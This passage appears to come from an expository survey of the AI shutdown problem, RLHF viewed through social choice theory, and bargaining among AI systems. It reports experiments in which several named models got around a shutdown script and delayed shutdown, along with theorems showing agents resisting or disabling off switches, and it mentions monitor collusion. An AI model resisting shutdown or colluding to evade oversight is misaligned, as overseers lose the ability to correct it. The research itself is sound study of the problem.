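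With β = 5, the human in the example allows the good plan 88% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time. Deferring yields about 7.9, so the robot defers. With β = 10, the human allows the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring then yields only 6.3, so the robot acts without asking.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

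Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here S is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the human's decision, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would lose by deferring if that decision had nothing to do with the plan.

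### When the robot's model is wrong

Whether the robot defers depends on its model of the human, which may be wrong. If the human errs 5% of the time, deferring yields 8.45. But if the robot estimates the error rate at 25%, it expects deferring to yield 6.25 and acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such errors to future work. They also assumed that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

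The robot's list of possible goals may also be wrong, and uncertainty about its goal makes it correctable only if the right goal is on that list. Soares and colleagues had already raised this problem in 2015. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and who expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. But it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal, so it would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them.

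The robot may also misjudge whether the human is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) distinguishes a literal human, who acts as if no robot were watching, from a pedagogic one, who tries to teach. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is teaching. The paper proves that, in any game with shared payoffs, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does better than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

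In the office example, a literal robot that sees one paperclip and one staple concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, as the teacher wanted. But a literal human whose θ is 0.52 makes two paperclips, and a pedagogic robot infers a strong preference from this. A designer who doesn't know how people will behave therefore has some reason to build a literal robot.

### Goals and mistakes

Watching people for longer would improve the robot's predictions, but would not necessarily tell it what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a robot that already knows what a person would do in every situation. They treated the person's policy π as the product of a reward function R and a "planner" p, which stands for the person's way of turning goals into actions, including any biases:

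p(R) = π.

The robot knows the person's policy π and has to work out both their planner p and their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function fits the person's behavior, given a suitable planner. The person might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, or want the reverse and always choose the worst way to get it, or want nothing and follow a fixed habit. Savage and Allais had faced the same difficulty. They agreed about what people choose, but could not tell from the choices whether people were making a mistake.

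Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem, because the trivial explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and takes good care of themselves behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and always chooses the worst way of becoming ill. This part of their argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to write it.

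The noisily rational model allows for human error by assuming that mistakes are random. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone wants to quit smoking but gives in every evening, then under this model a year of lapses is strong evidence that they want to smoke.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggested giving the robot "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that it cannot learn from observation alone. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. The robot would need them even if it asked people what they want, because it would still have to decide when to believe the answer.

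Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that also works when the human is not fully rational. In the larger problems solved this way, the robot still learned from the human's teaching. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human has limited rationality, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will disable its off switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference, but the example with error rates above 0.18 shows that it isn't sufficient.

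These results still require someone to supply a model of how people choose, though for the off switch the model can be fairly crude. In the first example, the robot only needs to know that the human judges this plan correctly more than 82% of the time. It does not need to know all of the human's goals. Accuracy above 82% is often reasonable to assume for an adult, but less so if the plan is too complicated for them to understand.

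### Shutdown with incomplete preferences

A robot in an assistance game defers because its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences. Elliott Thornley, who had argued that money pumps do not force agents to have complete preferences, looked for a design that would work even if training gave the agent the wrong goal.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, first extended Soares and colleagues' results beyond expected utility maximizers. Under some plausible conditions, an agent that could leave the shutdown button alone will instead try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, or try to cause one if it prefers the button pressed. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient it is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

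Completeness is one of the conditions. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short run that makes 5 paperclips and a long run that makes 8. If the long run makes 9 instead, the agent must prefer the long run, so it may resist shutdown. In online comments, Thornley, posting as EJT, argued that the 2015 attempt failed because it considered only agents with complete preferences.

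Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defined preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

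In Thornley's example, someone with no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. A POST agent, by contrast, has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they become.

POST, together with some further conditions, implies what Thornley calls neutrality. A neutral agent will not accept worse results at each possible shutdown time to change the odds of when shutdown happens. Suppose an AI system is summarizing a legal case. It has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It could spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected score would write it. A neutral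 agent would not, because the summary would be worse whenever shutdown came. Neutrality would rule out such trades even for an agent that cared only about paperclips.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts the theorems show that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter most. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down gives an AI system new evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad notes that this is the lesson of the assistance game, and that an imperfectly aligned system might still care enough about people to comply. This is a fair objection to using the theorems as a prediction, but a weaker one to using POST as a safeguard, since POST is meant to work when an agent does not care enough.

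Thorstad also objects that POST makes an agent less useful. Even if pressing a button would give a POST agent time to collect many more coins, it presses the button only half the time. Thornley answers that agents in the real world can rarely choose their shutdown time with certainty. When every option leaves some chance of each possible shutdown time, a neutral agent chooses whatever works best given those times. The experiments so far have not tested how useful such an agent would be overall.

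### Training results

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. An agent earned less reward if it kept choosing the same trajectory length over a series of runs. Since the agents could not remember their earlier choices, the best policy was to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available, and they learned to do this.

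Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to larger agents and to language models. The language models chose when to shut down and what quality of work to deliver. An earlier version of the paper reported that the training roughly halved the average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown. The team then found that the order of the options had partly caused some of its results, and in October 2026 it published new experiments on four other models.

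The table shows how often the models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gave something up to delay shutdown, in questions like the one about the legal summary. The last two columns cover questions where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Ordinary training | POST training | Ordinary training, small gain | POST training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
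| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training changed how the models answered kinds of questions they had not seen before, and the change was not just added randomness. Randomness alone would push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% when the gain was small. The models still influenced shutdown in at least about 95% of their answers when doing so had no downside and improved the work for at least one shutdown time. But on the main test, all four delayed shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers, whereas a neutral agent would never do so. They were also small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns.

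Neutrality also leaves one of the problems from 2015 unsolved. If building another machine would improve the results at every possible shutdown time, a neutral agent may build it, and POST does not guarantee that the new machine will allow shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that the easiest machine to build is an exact copy, which would also be neutral.

### Shutdown in current systems

Developers of large language models do not list possible human goals and assign each a probability, so they can't use the off-switch formula to check whether a model will defer. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, many proposed solutions to the shutdown problem are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's systems. For now, researchers mostly study shutdown by observing what models do.

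In one experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

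Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions explained how to comply. The models also stopped resisting when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. One would expect this behavior from an agent that treats a request as evidence about what people want, but also from a model that simply follows clear instructions.

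More recent tests use realistic tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to insert a shutdown request at any point in a recording of an AI agent's work. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from a trusted operator. The off-switch game has no equivalent of the signature check, because its robot always knows who is pressing the switch.

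## Training on human preferences, 2017–2026

The robot in an assistance game infers what a person wants from what the person does. Developers of large language models use a more direct method. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to give answers that people would choose. Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in 2017. By 2024, it had become the main way that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made their models more capable and controllable. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, published that year by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, examined whose preferences RLHF serves.

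### From comparisons to behavior

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. People compare pairs of its answers, usually following instructions such as "choose the more helpful answer". Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this works because people can recognize good answers much more easily than they can define them.

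The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

If the rewards are 2 and 1, for example, the predicted probability that a person prefers the option with the higher reward is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the predicted probability of people's actual choices. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), which is about 0.31 if the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

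In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the original. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(t × r),

where t is larger if the penalty is weaker. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, aims for the same result without training a separate reward model.

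The formula for P is the Bradley–Terry model, and also the noisily rational choice rule from the off-switch game. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a similar model in 1927, in which people compare two things by their underlying values plus random, normally distributed errors. Ernst Zermelo used the Bradley–Terry formula in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a version for any number of options from the axiom that the ratio between a person's chances of choosing two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.

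The military had little to do with this work. Thurstone and Zermelo published long before RAND existed, and Bradley and Terry worked at an agricultural experiment station in Virginia. Luce had the closest connection to the military, since the Office of Naval Research had supported his earlier work on game theory at Columbia.

### How a reward model counts votes

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a single set of values. Suppose instead that annotators really disagree, with 55% ranking three answers A, B, C and 45% ranking them B, C, A. Then A beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, and everyone prefers B to C.

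If the developers collect many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A. It also predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

These rewards rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count, which here gives 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. The average scores are 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 for A, 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 for B, and 0.45 for C.

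Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the best-fitting reward model ranks answers by their total wins, known as the Borda count, provided that the model can give any number to any answer and that every pair is equally likely to come up. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. In the example, the reward model predicts that B wins 63% of the time against A and 82% against C, while the true figures are 45% and 100%. Both pairs add up to 1.45. Because an answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, it also has more actual wins.

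Choosing B is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, and that critics say it favors bland ones. But even when the preference for the compromise is modest, the optimization stage can make the model give that answer almost every time. If the original model gives all three answers equally often and t is 5, the trained model gives B 93% of the time and A 7%.

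Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many clean their data by recording only the majority's choice for each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward model to such data ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests and comes first. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) extends this idea with penalties for wrong predictions that reproduce several classical voting rules.

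The result also depends on which answers are in the sample. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the sample contains nine paraphrases of A, and people choose at random between any two of them. Each version of A then wins 5.10 comparisons on average against the ten other answers, while B wins 5.05, so A overtakes B even though nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work is described in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, fix this by giving less weight to answers that have many near neighbors, which requires choosing how to measure the distance between two answers.

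### Hidden disagreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts those who need the aid.

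The same thing happens when developers combine comparisons that follow different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A single reward model cannot identify which instruction produced a given choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. The range was wide where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favor harmful answers to prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training.

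Annotators who understand the voting rule have a reason to lie. If the 55% in the three-answer example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and A would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that standard RLHF can be manipulated in this way. Some rules are harder to manipulate in simple cases. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people who rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. The first person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

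In a paper written after a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should choose an aggregation rule deliberately instead of inheriting one from a statistical formula. A developer could ask a jury to rank the answers to each prompt, combine the rankings by an explicit rule, and train the reward model on the result. Or it could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulate a vote among a representative sample of them. They also asked who should be on the jury, which no voting rule can settle.

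### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count at least satisfies unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher score. Real reward models may not, because they compute rewards from features of the answers, so changing one answer's reward also changes others.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that Bradley–Terry training and a wide class of similar methods can give an answer that every annotator prefers a lower reward than the alternative. Bradley–Terry training can also fail to adopt the majority's ranking, even when that ranking is consistent and the reward model could represent it.

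In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use a single voter to explain the problem. Suppose a reward model can use only two features, which we can call detail and accuracy, and the total size of its weights is limited. The voter cares five times as much about accuracy as about detail.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
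| a | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The voter prefers a to c and c to b. In two of the three comparisons, the answers differ a lot in detail and hardly at all in accuracy. The reward model can predict those two choices most confidently by putting almost all of its limited weight on detail, but it then ranks c below b, contrary to the only voter's preference. With several voters, this can happen without an explicit limit on the weight, because disagreement has a similar effect. When voters disagree about two answers, training penalizes a large difference in reward between them, whichever answer the model favors.

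Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with two more flexible kinds of reward model, polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They restored unanimity for the weighted-sum model by changing the data so that comparisons covered all combinations of features evenly and the two answers always differed by the same amount. Ge and colleagues instead changed the aggregation rule to one that ranks answers by majority contests but never contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns a weighted-sum reward model with fewer violations than Bradley–Terry training does, on both artificial and real data.

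These theorems show that violations are possible but don't establish how often they occur in the large networks that companies use. Developers can check this directly by looking for pairs on which the reward model disagrees with every annotator.

### The cost of not knowing how much people care

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 55% of users get a utility of 0.6 from answer X and 0.5 from answer Y, while the other 45% get 0 from X and 1 from Y. The average utility is 0.33 for X and 0.725 for Y. If everyone reliably picks the answer they like better, X wins 55% of the comparisons. A developer who trains the model to give X then provides less than half the average utility that Y would.

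Unreliable choices can help. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities multiplied by η, so a higher η means more reliable choices. If η is 5, users in the first group pick X only 62% of the time because they hardly care, while those in the second almost always pick Y, so X wins just 35% of the comparisons. If η is 50, X wins 55% again.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured this loss of information. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

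(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η),

which is about 2.5 when η is 5 and close to η/2 when η is large. The table compares two training methods for large η.

| Method | No limit on changes to the original model | Trained model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about η and a multiple of η² | Grows at least exponentially with η, and can be unlimited |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |

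The unlimited case arises when the two answers in a comparison are not chosen independently. Gölz and colleagues describe RLHF as serving a "mythical" user whose utilities best explain everyone's comparisons. They show that serving this user can leave real users badly off.

Nash learning from human feedback, the other method in the table, does not give each answer a single score. It treats training as a zero-sum game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers its answer to the other's. The goal is an equilibrium strategy, which must exist when the set of answers is finite, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Developers approximate this strategy by training a model against versions of itself.

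If the three voters from Arrow's example compared answers that favored disarmament, cold war and hot war, the equilibrium in Nash learning would be to give each answer a third of the time. If 55% of voters rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, the equilibrium is always to answer A, because 55% prefer it to each alternative. RLHF would produce B. Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee, but B would be the better answer if the 55% only slightly preferred A to B and the 45% hated A, and no method can determine whether that is the case without more information.

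The simplest remedy is to collect more information. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under some assumptions about people's utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. How long people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

A developer can also give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm that comes close to the best possible distortion bound for every listed group of users at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee is much simpler than answering a political question, but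 they could measure utility directly from ratings that the algorithm had not seen.

### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Training a single reward model on many people's choices closely resembles the problem Arrow studied, which was how to combine individual rankings into one. Rewards are numbers, so they always give a complete and transitive ranking. With three or more answers, the method must therefore violate one of Arrow's other conditions. Ordinary RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since adding answer C to the sample can reverse how the reward model ranks answers A and B.

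The theorem does not make training on many people's preferences hopeless. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from later research, that independence must be weakened to avoid dictators and vetoes, but that many reasonable rules then remain. When a reward model overrules a unanimous preference, the failure comes from the limits of the reward model rather than from the theorem, and a different rule can avoid it.

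The theorem does not apply to some other ways of training. Nash learning produces probabilities for answers and does not have to rank them. A system that adapts to each user needs no common ranking for matters that affect only that user. When annotators disagree about a fact, some are mistaken, and the developer's task is to find out who is right. Training with a program that checks solutions to math problems involves no votes.

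*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls impossibility theorems like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF, partly because a language model has a vast range of possible answers that changes during training. People's preferences may also be similar enough to avoid the impossibility. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same idea to a related task, combining model results on many tests into one ranking. Arrow's theorem is most relevant when people's values conflict, a single model must serve them all, and the developer knows only how they rank the answers.

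### Bargaining instead of voting

Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked what a machine should do when its owners disagree about them. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

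If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green cake to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy in advance. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum cannot follow this policy. Critch and Russell proved that the weights have to change with the evidence. The robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting the cake scores 20.

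The policy is in effect a bet. Like the neighbors who each expect to win in court, Alice and Bob cannot both be right. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than they would get by splitting the cake. Critch and Russell assume that the two have already heard each other's views and still disagree. Even so, a machine serving a whole society probably should not move power towards whoever predicts best, since people who predict badly have interests too. The theorem also does not set the starting weights, so the owners have to negotiate them.

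Lloyd's *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining* (2024) proposes bargaining as the target of alignment. Lloyd argues that both voting and maximizing a weighted average of people's moral views can miss attractive compromises. Suppose 60% of people want plan P and think plan Q worthless, while the other 40% think the reverse. A compromise would give each group 55% of what it wants. P beats the compromise in a vote and has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55. If both groups get nothing without a deal, Nash's bargaining solution is the compromise, because it maximizes the product of the groups' gains. That product is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30 for the compromise and 0 for P, which gives one group nothing.

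In the experiments in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), participants combining the preferences of several groups strongly preferred options that maximized Nash's product to those that maximized a utilitarian sum. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instructs a language model to simulate the negotiation by listing everyone involved and the possible actions, then working out what they would agree on if all of them could take part.

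Bargaining requires a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, and AI training has no obvious one. It could be the untrained model, no model at all, or whatever the developer would have released anyway. A group that is happy with the disagreement point can hold out for more, so whoever picks it strongly influences the result. A simulated negotiation also depends on how accurately the model predicts what each side would accept.

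### Are preferences the right target?

The disagreement described so far is about how to combine preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. They identify four assumptions behind much alignment research: that people act roughly as if maximizing a utility function, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that alignment with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that alignment with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

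Against the first assumption, they argue that people make systematic errors, hold some values that cannot be traded off on one scale, and construct many preferences on the spot from reasons and values. A reward model is trained on what people chose but not why, so it may be unreliable when those reasons no longer apply. Against the second, they draw on arguments like Thornley's about incomplete preferences. A person's preferences also change over time and with the situation, so it is unclear which preferences a system that serves that person for years should satisfy.

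Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For example, a student might want an AI tutor to write their essay. A good tutor would help the student write it instead, whereas a good ghostwriter would write it for them. On this view, no single powerful system needs to combine all of humanity's preferences, because different systems can follow different norms, and people with different goals can agree on what each system may do.

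In a draft manifesto, Edelman and Tan extend the complaint to game theory, social choice and welfare economics. These theories treat each individual's preferences as fixed and leave out the shared norms and beliefs that shape them. Edelman and Tan grant that this simplification made the mathematics manageable, but they blame it for some damage, such as social media platforms that treated people's clicks as their preferences and produced behavior resembling addiction.

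A defender of preferences can answer that clicks are poor evidence of what people want. Many heavy users would say, if asked, that they would prefer to spend less time on these platforms. Relying on preferences also protects people from designers who think they know better. A system that follows the norms of a good assistant may refuse a reasonable request because it conflicts with somebody else's idea of a good assistant.

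Norms don't remove the need to combine preferences. If the people affected by an AI tutor disagree about how much help it should give, they need a procedure to settle the disagreement, and their votes or offers will express their preferences. But no procedure can make all the moral decisions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's opinions only moves those decisions elsewhere, often where they go unnoticed, such as into the choice of whom to ask.

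The critique is stronger against treating a choice between two answers as a full account of what someone values than against using that choice as evidence. Annotators usually judge by criteria that the developer gives them, so their choices are often judgments about what a good assistant would say. Tan and colleagues complain that developers confuse these judgments with overall preferences, but developers can correct that mistake without giving up comparisons.

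### Written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, makes those criteria explicit. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model revises its own answers to fit the principles and is then trained on the revisions. Next, a model uses the principles to choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and its choices are used to train a reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula and reinforcement learning can be applied as before, with an AI system replacing most of the annotators.

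Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles as voters. One principle might favor the more helpful answer and another the less toxic one. Failures of unanimity look worse in this setting, because an answer could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. A few principles are also more likely to agree on a comparison than many annotators are, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity condition is more relevant here than in ordinary RLHF.

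Arrow's ban on dictators, by contrast, loses much of its appeal. Nobody is wronged if one principle always prevails over the others, and a rule against helping to build biological weapons probably should always prevail. Developers can also state how much weight each principle gets without comparing the feelings of different people.

The people behind the principles still disagree. Anthropic's researchers said they chose the first constitution in a "fairly ad-hoc way". A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, asked members of the public for principles, which brought back the problem of combining many people's views. Even a list that everyone accepts leaves some discretion to the model that compares the answers. If the list includes both helpfulness and avoiding harm without ranking them, that model has to decide which comes first.

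## Bargaining and cooperation among AI systems, 2019–2026

Voting and bargaining rules may settle what one AI system should do for many people, but they do not cover what happens when that system meets another. Trading agents for two rival banks can each do exactly what their own bank wants and still get into a ruinous fight. From 2019 on, a small group of researchers studied such encounters, taking many of their models from Nash, Schelling and the later theory of conflict between superpowers.

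### Why rational agents might fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, took up bargaining and cooperation among AI systems because it suspected that threats by powerful systems could be among the largest sources of such suffering. It gave the Cold War as a prime example of how dangerous threats can be. Clifton (2020) set out the group's research agenda in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

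Clifton begins with the puzzle of why wars happen, since fighting harms both sides and both should prefer a settlement that reflects who would probably win. Suppose two countries, or two AI systems acting for them, dispute a territory worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the stronger side and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the weaker one, so any division that gives the stronger side between 40 and 80 is better for both. If they cannot divide the territory, they could run a simulated war on a computer they both trust and give everything to the winner, which is worth an average of 60 to the stronger side and 40 to the weaker one.

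The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states might fight rather than settle. One reason is that they may have private information. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If the stronger side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, and the other puts its own chance at 60%, they expect 70 and 40 from war. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both. They could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Another reason is that they may agree on the odds but be unable to trust each other to keep to a settlement.

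Clifton expected AI to change both problems, since AI systems might be able to inspect one another's workings and modify themselves. That could make promises easier to believe, but also threats. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10. In one equilibrium, each drives on 10% of the time, so they crash 1% of the time. But a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins unless the other has just done the same. Clifton worried about "commitment races", in which AI systems or their owners hurry to bind themselves to threats before anyone else does.

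A more careful agent could commit to carry out its threat only if the other side refuses a fair split. This works if both sides calculate the same fair split. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, Nash's solution gave the first party about 67, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave the second about 38. If each party commits to the rule that favors it, their demands total about 105, and both carry out their threats. Clifton suggested committing to a bargaining procedure instead of a single proposal. The agenda also warned that naive use of idealized models of rationality might do more harm than good, as critics have argued it did in parts of Cold War strategy.

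The same vocabulary has returned to governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt co-wrote, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, calls the idea useful but questions the comparison with nuclear weapons.

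### Cooperative AI

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a broader field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They organized it around four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and courts.

In one example, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the road. The driver would gladly let other cars pass, but one of them might take the space. The driver needs a credible promise that no one will take it, so better information would not help.

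The prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty. A player who promises to cooperate whatever happens gives the other a reason to defect. But when a player makes a binding promise to match the other's choice, the other can choose only between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. Dafoe and colleagues noted that such conditional commitments are powerful but hard to construct. They also acknowledged that cooperative skills can do harm. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can often bind itself to a threat, and a group that cooperates well can use this against outsiders.

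*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete or check one another. Two pricing programs collude if they cooperate to keep prices high, and an AI monitor colludes with another AI agent if it keeps quiet when it is supposed to report that agent.

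### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one way to make a conditional commitment. Each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

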